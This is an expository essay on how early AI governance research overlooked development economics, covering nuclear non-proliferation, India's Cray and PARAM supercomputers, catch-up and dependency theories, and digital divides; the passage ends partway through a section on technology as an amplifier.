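# Development studies and the Global South in early AI governance research

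## Diffusion and proliferation: two ways to describe the spread of a technology

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies direct the development and use of artificial intelligence. The field took shape between about 2013 and 2019, and much of its early agenda came from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and its collaborators. These researchers mainly feared catastrophic risk, meaning serious harm to human wellbeing on a global scale, up to extinction. They also worried that rivalry between great powers, especially the United States and China, would push developers to neglect safety. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda is the best-known statement of the field's questions.

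Critics have since argued that the field largely neglected the questions about AI that were pressing for most of the world's people: whether useful systems would reach them, on whose terms, and who would keep the income. Researchers had studied questions of this kind for some seventy years, including why some poor countries caught up with rich ones while others fell behind, why computers reached some households so much later than others, and who did the badly paid work behind digital products. According to the critics, the early AI governance papers left out this work and treated the arrival of AI in poorer countries as a hazard to contain. The omission matters because researchers who see the spread of a technology mainly as a danger will recommend limits on access, and many of the people harmed by those limits live in countries that had no part in drawing them up.

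### Two words for one event

The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Economists usually study diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and countries, as a source of growth. Security scholars study proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, as something to limit.

A teaching hospital in Malawi might download a powerful open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. An economist who calls this diffusion wants to know whether the hospital can use the model, which depends on whether it works in Chichewa and who keeps the servers running when the power fails. The economist also asks whether clinics outside the cities benefit and whether local firms earn money from it. The evidence comes from surveys of use, patient outcomes and the record of earlier technologies,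 and the economist would probably recommend training, cheaper connections and better data in local languages.

A security analyst who calls the same download proliferation starts from the fact that somebody could now misuse the model in one more place outside the developer's control. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a system that helps scientists synthesise drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, and that users can remove its safeguards cheaply by training it further on dangerous data. The analyst therefore tests what the most dangerous users could do with the model, and recommends export licences, delayed release, or not publishing the parameters at all.

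Both descriptions are true, but a country that never receives the model counts as a failure of diffusion and as a success in preventing proliferation. A government that wants to weigh the benefit against the danger needs evidence on both, and researchers who have collected only one kind cannot make that comparison for it.

### The nuclear bargain

Security scholars took the word "proliferation" from the control of nuclear weapons. In the preamble to the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), the parties warn against "proliferation" and also recall United Nations resolutions against "wider dissemination", a milder phrase that did not catch on. Governments at the time expected the bomb to spread, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine *Asterisk*. Nine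 states have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, thinks this is mainly because governments weighed the disadvantages and decided against a bomb. He draws the lesson for AI that a powerful technology need not spread everywhere.

Specialists distinguish "horizontal" proliferation, the spread of weapons to new states, from "vertical" proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals. Robichaud judges that governments did much better at limiting the horizontal kind, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. In common use, "proliferation" now has only the horizontal sense, which directs attention to newcomers.

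The treaty was a bargain that banned the proliferation of nuclear weapons and promised the diffusion of civilian nuclear technology. Under Articles I and II, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 undertook not to pass such weapons on, and the other parties undertook not to acquire them. Under Article III, states without the bomb accepted safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to show that they were not diverting material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertook to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". The nuclear powers also promised, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament.

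The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works only if governments can tell peaceful nuclear technology from weapons technology. In 1974 India, which had declined to join the treaty, set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. Exporting states responded by listing items they would sell only under safeguards and forming an informal group, now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, that agrees guidelines for sensitive exports. The distinction is even harder to draw for AI. Klyman and Piliero find no separate capability that distinguishes harmful systems from peaceful ones, and Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that developers increasingly design AI for mass use.

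Developing countries have complained ever since that suppliers kept the restrictions and neglected the exchange. The non-aligned states, a bloc made up mostly of developing countries, objected to continuing limits on exports to developing countries in *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy*, a paper they submitted to a treaty meeting in 2019. They argued that the treaty does not forbid transfers on grounds of "sensitivity", so long as the IAEA applies its safeguards, and warned that obstruction would widen the gap between developed and developing countries. They repeated their case before the 2026 review conference. The 2019 paper cites no refused project, so it is better evidence that these states object to the limits than that the limits have harmed developing countries.

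Suppliers read Article IV more narrowly. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, describe the American position that the article gives no unconditional right to technology and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims. In *NPT Article IV*, a statement to the 2005 review conference, the US delegation called some of the complaints "spurious". France has argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items, but has conceded that the rules for those items might be too strict. Western suppliers also point to the help they already give, much of it through the IAEA. The United States alone has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries. The treaty's wording partly supports each side, since it promises the "fullest possible exchange" but grants the right to nuclear energy only "in conformity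 with Articles I and II".

### India's supercomputers

By the 1980s American officials were applying the same reasoning to computers, and "proliferation", a word for the spread of bombs, came to cover a general-purpose machine. Johnston (1998) reports in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that in 1984 the United States and Japan negotiated a plan to control supercomputer exports. In 1989, Johnston adds, Senator John Glenn warned that proliferation "also takes place through a more insidious route", by which Glenn meant the simulation of weapons without a test explosion.

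India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The machine could turn satellite and ground data into a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on a less powerful computer, *The Christian Science Monitor* reported in *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (1986). US officials replied that it could also be used to design nuclear weapons and break codes, and some feared that the technology would leak to the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. Negotiators were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. India rejected proposals that Americans operate the machine or make surprise inspections, because it considered that they infringed its sovereignty.

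The two sides reached a deal in 1987. In a March letter held by the National Security Archive, President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the negotiated safeguards were a satisfactory basis for the sale. In October the two governments signed agreements covering a one-processor Cray X-MP/14, after Washington had balked at selling the two-processor X-MP/24, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, an Indian minister told parliament in a written answer (Rajya Sabha, 1987) that the smaller model used the same processor as the larger one and met the country's needs. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting dedicated the machine on 25 March 1989.

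The Cray supercomputer came with humiliating terms. It stayed under direct US security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). One participant, the climate scientist Jagadish Shukla, remembers fences, armed guards and a rule that kept everyone of Indian origin except him away from the machine, as retold in *Truth bombs about climate change* (Modi, 2025).

In 1987 India decided to build its own supercomputer. In August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), with a three-year budget of 375 million rupees, about 12 million dollars. According to Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, C-DAC's engineers linked many cheap processors in parallel instead of building one very fast one. Their first full machine, the PARAM 8000, had 256 processors and a theoretical peak of one gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations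 a second. In real applications it sustained between a tenth and a fifth of that. Patnaik dates its delivery to August 1991, while C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* dates it to July.

Ten months before C-DAC existed, the United States refused India one supercomputer model but agreed to release a smaller one, a Cray, which was in place in India more than two years before the PARAM 8000. These dates do not fit the familiar story, which C-DAC also tells, that India built a supercomputer because the United States denied it one. Patnaik more carefully attributes the decision to delays in getting the Cray and a firm belief that Indian engineers could do the work.

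Cray built another X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but that sale collapsed. The Bush administration argued for two years over how to keep the machine from weapons work, and India gave up waiting in December 1992, as Stuart Auerbach of *The Washington Post* reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993). The PARAM 8000 was more than a year old by then, so the failed sale cannot explain why India built it, though having the PARAM probably made it easier for India to abandon the purchase.

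Both sides in Washington said the outcome proved them right. Lisa Kjaer of Cray told Auerbach that the government had "essentially created competition" for American firms. Gary Milhollin, who directed a think tank opposed to nuclear exports, answered that India's need to develop its own machine vindicated the policy. Kjaer was judging the controls by their effect on sales, and Milhollin by the obstacles they created. The controls certainly delayed India and left it with a smaller machine, but their effect on its weapons is much less clear. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, long before it owned a Cray, and the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that personal computers are adequate for simple bomb designs. It added that faster machines could help India and Pakistan use the data from their nuclear tests of May 1998.

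PARAM did not make India self-sufficient either, because it replaced some of the country's dependence on foreign computers with dependence on foreign chips. C-DAC imported the chips, and the GAO found that later models ran on American microprocessors and that India's capability still lagged well behind that of the leading countries. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre had built its own computer because Washington barred the Cray from nuclear research, but Martin and Raghuram found that by 1996 it was planning to buy a Cray.

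Other countries could not easily have done the same, because C-DAC and its partners drew on established laboratories and the first PARAM machines took more than 300 person-years of work. A country without such engineers would have gone without the computer. The episode is also a poor example of a broken nuclear bargain, because India had not joined the NPT and so had no claim under Article IV.

### The Global South, and what the charge depends on

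In 1987 the *Los Angeles Times* called India a "Third World nation". The usual term today is Global South, which groups the countries of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia by economic and political position more than by latitude. It includes India, which lies north of the equator, but not Australia. Some writers prefer "Global Majority" because most of the world's people live in these countries.

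One objection to either label is that it groups very different countries and suggests that they want the same things. Nuclear diplomacy partly supports this objection. The non-aligned parties to the NPT ask for freer transfers to themselves but demand a total ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty, including India and Pakistan. China sponsored three General Assembly resolutions, in 2021, 2022 and 2024, that gave developing states a platform to oppose export controls, but it also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as Maletta and colleagues observe. A second objection is that either label hides inequality within countries, for instance between a research institute in Bangalore and a village without reliable electricity. Either label is still convenient for describing countries that mostly obtain advanced technology on terms set elsewhere, provided that the writer says which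 countries a claim is about.

Whether the critics of AI governance are right depends on three questions. The first is what the early agendas included about poorer countries, since giving them one sentence is a different fault from never mentioning them. The second is whether the authors equated diffusion with proliferation, so that any spread of AI counted as a danger, or worried only about particular capabilities. The third is whether the missing research would have changed their conclusions. Someone who believes that a model could help to kill millions of people may read every study of technological catch-up and still want to restrict the model, though perhaps in a different way and with something offered in return.

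## Research on technological catch-up and dependency, 1949 to 2018

Development studies examines why some countries are poor and how their economies, institutions and living conditions change. Early AI governance researchers who turned to the field would have found two groups of theorists who disagree about the spread of technology. Catch-up theorists study how a poorer country narrows its gap in technology and income with the leading countries. Most see foreign technology as an opportunity that a country may or may not be able to use. Dependency theorists study countries whose development depends on decisions made abroad and on technology and capital controlled there. They doubt such countries can get foreign technology on terms that would let them close the gap.

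### The advantages of backwardness

Karl Marx had written that the more industrial country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) accepted this only in a broad sense. Germany followed Britain in industrializing in the nineteenth century, but it did so differently, because latecomers could borrow what Britain had to invent. The further behind a country started, the more it stood to gain from buying the newest machinery at once, but the harder this was to do, since modern plants had become large and expensive while local savings were small.

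Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialized late found substitutes for what they lacked. British manufacturers had financed much of their growth from profits. In Germany, large banks gave industry long-term loans and helped to run it. Russia's banks were too weak for this, so the state taxed the peasants and paid for railways and heavy industry. The most backward countries held down consumption the most, so much of the hardship fell on ordinary people.

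Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained the latecomer's advantage through the replacement of machines. When a firm in a leading country replaces a ten-year-old machine that was the best on sale when it was bought, the firm gains ten years of technical progress. A firm in a poorer country might replace a machine of the same age that was already twenty years out of date when it was bought. If it buys the best new model, it gains thirty years of progress in one step. These steps get smaller as the country approaches the leader, so catch-up tends to slow by itself.

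The evidence came from 16 industrialised countries between 1870 and 1979. Abramovitz ranked them by output per hour at the start and by growth afterwards, and found a correlation of −0.97, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The pattern was strong from 1950 to 1979 (−0.92), much weaker before 1913 (−0.59), and reversed between 1938 and 1950, when war damaged some countries far more than others. The choice of countries also biases the result towards convergence. In *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (1988), J. Bradford De Long objected to a similar study of the same 16 countries because a sample of countries that are rich today will show convergence almost automatically. When De Long added countries that looked just as promising in 1870, such as Argentina, Chile and Portugal, the convergence disappeared.

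Abramovitz partly explained the failures by arguing that a country has the greatest potential for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". Abramovitz called what the failing countries lacked social capability, a term borrowed from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky. It includes technical skill, experience of running large firms, banks that can raise capital for them, and openness to new competitors. Abramovitz admitted that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it", and the explanation is circular if economists can identify social capability only by looking at which countries grew.

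Later researchers preferred a narrower idea, absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, firms and institutions a country needs to use foreign technology productively. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed it for firms in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), arguing that a company does research both to invent things and to help its staff recognise and use what others have invented. Imitation therefore costs money and takes practice. India's established laboratories already had some of that practice when work on the PARAM supercomputer began.

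### How far behind a country settles

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) presented a simple model of the role of skills twenty years before Abramovitz's work. Its evidence came from American farms, where better-educated farmers adopted profitable innovations earlier. They could tell promising ideas from bad ones in the technical journals, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until a neighbour had succeeded.

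In the model, *T* is the best technology in existence and *A* is the technology that a country actually uses. Each year the country closes a fraction *c* of the gap between them:

d*A*/d*t* = *c*(*T* − *A*)

The fraction *c* rises with education. Meanwhile the frontier *T* grows at a constant rate *g*. Write *r* for the country's technology as a share of the frontier, *A*/*T*. Learning raises this share and the movement of the frontier lowers it:

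d*r*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *r*) − *gr*

The share stops changing when the two effects balance, which happens at

*r* = *c*/(*c* + *g*)

A country that closes 2% of its gap with the frontier each year (*c* = 2%) settles at half the frontier's level of technology if the frontier also grows at 2% a year. At that point the gap is as large as the country's own technology, so closing 2% of it improves that technology by 2%, and the country keeps pace. If frontier growth jumps to 6%, the country at first still grows at only 2% and falls behind. As the gap grows relative to the country's own technology, closing 2% of it produces faster growth. At one quarter of the frontier, the gap is three times the country's own technology, so the country grows at 6% and stops losing ground. To stay at one half, it would have to raise *c* to 6%.

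The fall from one half to one quarter is fairly quick, with half of it taking about nine years. The country's technology still improves throughout, and by the end it is improving three times as fast as before. Faster progress at the frontier therefore leaves the country further behind but better off in absolute terms, and a reader's judgment of it will depend on which of the two matters more.

Nelson and Phelps also offered a simpler version in which a country uses the technology that was at the frontier a fixed number of years earlier. With a lag of 20 years, the country's technology level is about 67% of the frontier level if the frontier grows at 2% a year, and about 30% if it grows at 6%. In both versions, the return to education rises with the rate of technological change and is zero when technology does not change.

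These results depend on strong assumptions, and Nelson and Phelps called the models "excessively simple". The models assume that the speed of the frontier does not affect how hard it is to learn, that the country invents nothing itself, and that no patent, licence fee or export control limits its access to the technology. In the models, any country with a *c* above zero, however small, ends up growing as fast as the leader.

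Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, relaxed some of these assumptions. They let countries innovate as well as imitate, and they tested a second version in which learning also gets harder the further a country is behind the leader, perhaps because very advanced techniques are poorly suited to poor countries. In that version, a country that only imitates grows at *c*(1 − *r*), which can never exceed *c*. If *c* is 2% and the frontier grows at 6%, its technology level relative to the frontier keeps falling towards zero instead of settling at one quarter.

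Growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fitted this harsher version better. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they estimated the threshold from growth over the same 35 years. The finding is still hopeful for most countries, because by 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger remained below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

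### Windows of opportunity

In these models, the frontier moves smoothly in one direction, so latecomers always follow the same path. Carlota Pérez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that the path sometimes changes, giving newcomers a chance to enter early. Pérez restated the argument for a wider audience in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target* (2001).

Poorer countries usually receive a technology once it is mature. By then the work is routine, unskilled workers can do it, and low wages are an advantage, so firms in rich countries are willing to move production abroad. But there is little left to gain, because markets have stopped growing, profits are thin, the plant is expensive, and engineers have already made most of the possible improvements. Pérez thinks that mature industries can give a country basic skills and infrastructure but are very unlikely to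 let it catch up.

The middle of a technology's life is no better for newcomers, because the leading firms hold patents and years of experience. The best moment is near the beginning, when much of the knowledge behind a new family of technologies is still public and available in universities, and production does not yet need much capital. Experience with the older technology may even be a handicap. Pérez gives Silicon Valley's thousands of successful imitators around the world as an example. These windows of opportunity come with technological revolutions, which Pérez dates to roughly every half-century. To use one, a country still needs good infrastructure and demanding local customers, and it may have to develop these beforehand through mature industries.

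Pérez supports the argument with history and with schematic curves of rising and falling entry costs. A government could not use either to tell in advance that a window was opening or how long it would stay open. But if the argument is broadly right, the timing of a restriction matters as much as its length. A five-year delay in getting a mature technology does a country little harm, while the same delay when the technology is new may make it miss the whole opportunity.

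### Arrival and use

By the 2010s, economists could check how technologies had spread. Comin and Mestieri followed 25 major technologies in 139 countries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, a 2017 manuscript that became a journal article in 2018. The earliest was the mule spindle of 1779, used for spinning cotton, and the latest was the internet, which they date to 1983.

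Comin and Mestieri started from the fact that the use of a technology tends to rise along a similar curve in every country. If a country's curve lies to the right of the others, the technology arrived late, and the delay is the adoption lag. If the curve levels off lower down, people there use the technology less even after it has had time to spread, which they call a lower intensity of use. They adjusted for richer countries buying more of everything, and compared each country with an average of 17 Western ones, a group that includes Japan. Of 1,841 country-technology pairs, 1,189 gave estimates precise and plausible enough to keep.

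The average adoption lag was 42 years. The table lists seven of the technologies, with averages across all countries with usable estimates, including Western ones.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindle | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Car | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Tractor | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
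| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags shrank faster outside the West, by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.8% in Western countries. But the gap in intensity of use widened. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1983 only about a quarter as intensively.

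The trend is less steady than it appears from those two figures. The gap is wider for cars and tractors than for personal computers, which are much newer. The estimate for spindles is also based on only 23 countries. Comin and Mestieri considered whether the gap had opened just once, around 1860, but found that continuous widening fitted the data somewhat better. Either way, the gap in use is larger for most technologies of the past 150 years than for those of the early Industrial Revolution.

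Comin and Mestieri put the two trends, in how late technologies arrived and how much they were used, into a model of economic growth. The average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, an increase in the ratio by a factor of 3.9. Using only differences in how technologies spread, the model produced a factor of 2.9, or about 75% of the actual increase. When they held the gap in use at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. The late arrival of technology mattered a good deal in the nineteenth century, but the divergence in the twentieth came from weaker use.

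A technology can reach nearly every country within a few years and still leave them further apart. This is probably the most important finding in the catch-up literature for anyone who wants poorer countries to benefit from a new technology. It also shows that people can learn little from the date a technology arrives, whether they hope for diffusion or fear proliferation.

Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity covers everything that holds a technology back once it has arrived, from bad roads and scarce credit to taxes and politically connected rivals. They did not try to explain why use diverged. A follower of Abramovitz would see weak social capability in these obstacles, whereas dependency theorists had looked for the cause of divergence outside the country.

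### Terms of trade and dependency

Dependency theory grew out of an argument about commodity prices. In 1949 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch wrote *The Economic Development of Latin America and its Principal Problems* for the United Nations commission on the region, which he soon led. Hans Singer, a UN economist, independently reached a similar conclusion in *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries* (1950). According to what economists now call the Prebisch–Singer thesis, the prices of raw materials and food tend to fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactured goods. This worsens the terms of trade, the ratio of export prices to import prices, for countries that export raw materials and food and import manufactured goods.

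If a country sells coffee at $1,000 a tonne and buys tractors at $10,000 each, it must sell ten tonnes of coffee to buy one tractor. If coffee later rises to $1,200 and tractors to $18,000, it must sell 15 tonnes. Its terms of trade have fallen by a third, although the price of coffee has gone up. If its farmers have meanwhile learned to grow 15 tonnes with the labour that used to produce ten, that labour still buys only one tractor, and the whole gain from their 50% rise in productivity has gone to foreigners.

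Prebisch attributed the fall in commodity prices relative to the prices of manufactured goods to differences in how workers are paid. In industrial countries, unions and large firms turn higher productivity into higher wages and profits. In poor countries, many underemployed people compete for each job, which keeps wages low, so higher productivity makes exports cheaper. Singer added that as people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, so demand for farm products rises slowly.

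The original evidence was weak. Prebisch relied on British trade prices, which showed the relative price of primary goods falling from 100 in the late 1870s to about 64 in the late 1930s. Critics replied that cheaper shipping accounted for part of the fall, because Britain recorded import prices at its own ports. They also said the figures did not adjust for improvements in manufactured goods. Later work has supported a milder version of the thesis. In *Primary Commodity Prices, Manufactured Goods Prices, and the Terms of Trade of Developing Countries* (1988), Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang found a fall of about 0.5% a year between 1900 and 1986. In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (2010), David Harvey and colleagues studied 25 commodities over as much as four centuries. They found a significant downward trend in 11 of them for all or part of the period, and no clear trend in the other 14.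 Even when prices fall, a country may not be losing from trade, since its farmers may be raising output faster than the price falls.

Prebisch wanted Latin American countries to make more of their own manufactured goods, protected by tariffs. Many tried this policy, known as import substitution. Pérez judges that it brought gradual but significant progress from the late 1950s to the late 1970s, partly because firms in rich countries welcomed new markets for mature products. Results worsened in most countries that kept the policy after the information revolution changed those firms' interests.

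The economist Andre Gunder Frank drew a more radical conclusion in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966). Frank argued that trade and conquest had made poor countries poor by sending their surplus from villages to provincial towns, then to national capitals, and finally to Europe and North America. Poor countries were therefore not just at an earlier stage of the path rich countries had followed. As evidence, Frank noted that the sugar coast of north-eastern Brazil had once been closely tied to Europe and was now among the poorest parts of the country, and that Latin American industry had grown most when wars and the depression of the 1930s weakened such ties. Frank concluded that a country would do better to loosen them. The obvious objection is that countries with few ties to the world economy, such as Ethiopia and Nepal, were also very poor.

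In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who later became president of Brazil, and Enzo Faletto, a Chilean, argued that dependent economies could still grow. They described foreign companies that had begun to make cars and household appliances in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina and sell them to the local middle class. These companies gained when the local economy grew, but they kept control of the technology. The host countries still had to import their most advanced machinery, and much of the population could not afford the products. The mix of growth and dependence varied with the bargains that governments, local businesses and foreign firms had struck in each country.

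This version fits the facts better than Frank's but is harder to test, because it is compatible with both growth and stagnation. Sanjaya Lall made a sharper objection in *Is 'Dependence' a Useful Concept in Analysing Underdevelopment?* (1975). Canada and Belgium relied on foreign capital more heavily than India or Pakistan did, yet nobody called them underdeveloped, so dependence on foreign firms is not enough by itself to keep a country poor.

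### The campaign for a code on technology transfer

Dependency theorists had more success in showing that technology often came with harsh conditions. The economist Constantine Vaitsos, who advised the Andean countries, examined their licensing contracts with foreign firms in *Intercountry Income Distribution and Transnational Enterprises* (1974). About four in five contracts barred the buyer from exporting the product at all. Many also required the buyer to get ingredients or parts from the seller, and in Colombia foreign-owned drug companies paid their parent firms on average more than twice the world price for such imports. A factory could therefore acquire a technology but be unable to earn the export income that might have paid for its next machine.

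In 1974 developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77, won a UN General Assembly resolution for a New International Economic Order. Its programme of action called for an international code of conduct on technology transfer. The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) prepared a text, and formal negotiations opened in Geneva in 1978.

The Group of 77 wanted a binding code that would outlaw clauses harmful to a buyer's development. Western governments wanted voluntary guidelines, and would condemn a clause only if it restricted competition unreasonably. They argued that most technology belonged to private firms, which governments could not order to share it, and that heavy regulation would make those firms less willing to sell licences. The two sides also disagreed over whether the rules should cover dealings between a company and its foreign subsidiaries, and over which country's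 courts and laws should settle disputes. They agreed on much of the remaining text, but the sixth session ended in 1985 without a code, and governments never adopted one.

Some countries had already passed their own rules. The Andean countries, for instance, had agreed in 1970 to reject licences that banned exports. By the 1990s, international rules were moving the other way. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, required nearly all members to protect patents. In return, its Article 66.2 obliges developed countries to give their firms incentives to transfer technology to the least developed ones. Suerie Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, found that only about a fifth of the programmes that rich countries reported under the article involved technology transfer aimed at those countries. Governments had defined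 the restrictions much more precisely than the help, as they had in the nuclear treaty, which promised the "fullest possible exchange".

### South Korea and Taiwan

While diplomats argued over the code, South Korea and Taiwan were catching up. Both had been Japanese colonies, depended on the United States for aid and defence, and exported a large share of their output. According to Frank's theory, they should have stayed poor. In 1960 South Korea's output per head, in current dollars, was below Ghana's. By 2018 South Korea was rich, and the two economies together made most of the world's advanced memory and logic chips.

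Many economists took this as proof that open markets work and that dependency theory was wrong. Three scholars of industrial policy answered that the two governments had done much more than open their markets. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) described how the South Korean state gave chosen firms cheap loans and protection from imports, and demanded exports in return. Firms that missed their targets risked losing this support. The government also limited foreign ownership and preferred Korean firms to license technology and learn to run it themselves. After Western lenders and the World Bank judged that an integrated steelworks would be unprofitable, South Korea built one with Japanese money and engineers. It opened in 1973 and became one of the most efficient in the world.

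Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) found a similar pattern in Taiwan, where the state relied more on public enterprises and research institutes. In 1976 a government institute sent engineers to the American company RCA to learn how to make chips, and its work later led to the founding of TSMC, now the largest contract chipmaker. Ha-Joon Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) extended the argument to the rich countries. Britain had protected its early industries, and American tariffs on manufactured goods averaged between 40% and 50% in 1875. Chang accused these countries of forbidding others the policies they had used to grow rich themselves.

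The World Bank conceded in *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) that most of the governments it studied had intervened heavily, but it gave more credit to schooling, high savings and stable economic management. It concluded that support for exports had worked, while support for particular industries generally had not. Neither side could observe how South Korea would have developed without industrial policy. Douglas Irwin, reviewing Chang's book in 2004, noted that it covers only countries that succeeded and leaves out those that may have used the same policies and failed. De Long had found the same fault in the evidence for convergence.

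Dependency theorists replied that South Korea and Taiwan had received treatment few countries could expect. American aid paid for most of South Korea's imports in the 1950s, and the United States kept its market open to Korean and Taiwanese goods while tolerating protectionism from both, because it needed them as allies against communism. This is a fair point about how easily other countries could copy the two economies, but it does not support Frank's argument, since close ties to the leading power helped both. Cardoso and Faletto had at least expected growth, but they had not expected firms in such countries to end up leading industries whose technology they had once licensed from abroad.

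The disagreement matters for any argument about access to a new technology. In the Nelson and Phelps model, a restriction that slows learning lowers *c* and leaves a country permanently further behind. A reader of Amsden would worry less about access than about whether local firms could take the technology apart and improve it. A follower of Frank might welcome an embargo as a push towards local industry, though India's PARAM only partly supports that view. Critics who say that AI governance researchers ignored development studies therefore need to specify which development scholars they mean.

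## Research on digital divides, from 1984

In 1982, the member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, agreed in Nairobi to set up a commission on the spread of telephones. The Independent Commission for World Wide Telecommunications Development, chaired by the retired British diplomat Donald Maitland, published its report, *The Missing Link*, in 1985. The commission counted about 600 million telephones in the world, three-quarters of them in nine industrialised countries. Tokyo had more telephones than the whole of Africa, and two-thirds of the world's people had no access to one. Low-income countries produced 5% of the world's output but had only 1.8% of its telephones.

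The commissioners had good anecdotes about the benefits of telephones. Small farmers in Sri Lanka, for example, had been selling their produce for 50% to 60% of the Colombo price, and got 80% to 90% once they could find out that price by telephone. But the commissioners did no research of their own, and they admitted that the correlation between telephones and national income did not show which caused the other. Some of them also came from the industry, including the chairman of the Japanese manufacturer NEC and a former president of AT&T.

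The Maitland Commission did not think telephones were enough by themselves. Its members wrote that a call from a patient to a doctor achieves little if nobody can take the patient to hospital or deliver the drugs. Their goal was still to bring virtually everyone within easy reach of a telephone by the early twenty-first century.

Mobile networks have since brought the world close to that goal. ITU (2026) estimates that 97% of people live within range of at least a 3G signal, but that only 76% use the internet. At least a fifth of the world's population therefore has a signal but is not online.

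### Access, skills and outcomes

The phrase "digital divide" caught on in the 1990s, when it meant the gap between people who had a computer or an internet connection and people who did not. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration popularized it with *Falling Through the Net* (1999), which used a December 1998 Census survey of about 48,000 households. Urban households with incomes of $75,000 or more were over twenty times as likely to have the internet at home as rural households with the lowest incomes. Companies already sold connections across most of the country, but many families could not afford one or saw no need for one.

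Researchers then noticed large differences among people who were already online, which the sociologist Eszter Hargittai called the second-level digital divide in 2002. Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk measured it in *Internet Skills and the Digital Divide* (2011) by observing 109 people in the Netherlands, one of the best-connected countries in the world, as they attempted set tasks. The participants completed 80% of the tasks that tested basic operation, such as using a browser, 62% of those that required finding information, and only 22% of those that required using that information to reach a goal of their own. These skills are roughly the individual equivalent of absorptive capacity. Better-educated people did better on every kind of task. The sample is small and Dutch, so the percentages do not apply to Malawi, but a connection alone seems unlikely to achieve more in a country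 with less schooling.

The third level concerns whether people who have the technology and use it end up better off. The best evidence comes from Peru, which bought hundreds of thousands of cheap laptops from the One Laptop per Child project. *Technology and Child Development* (Julian Cristia and colleagues, 2012) reported a randomised trial in 319 rural primary schools. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used computers much more at school and at home. After about 15 months, their scores in mathematics and language were no better than in the comparison schools, although they did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning. A follow-up over ten years, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto and colleagues, 2025), found no effect on how many pupils finished school or went to university. The pupils had become better at using computers, but their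 teachers had made little use of the laptops in class.

### Technology as an amplifier

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who had helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, offered an explanation for such results. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) argued that technology multiplies the existing abilities and intentions of people and institutions but cannot substitute for either where it is missing.

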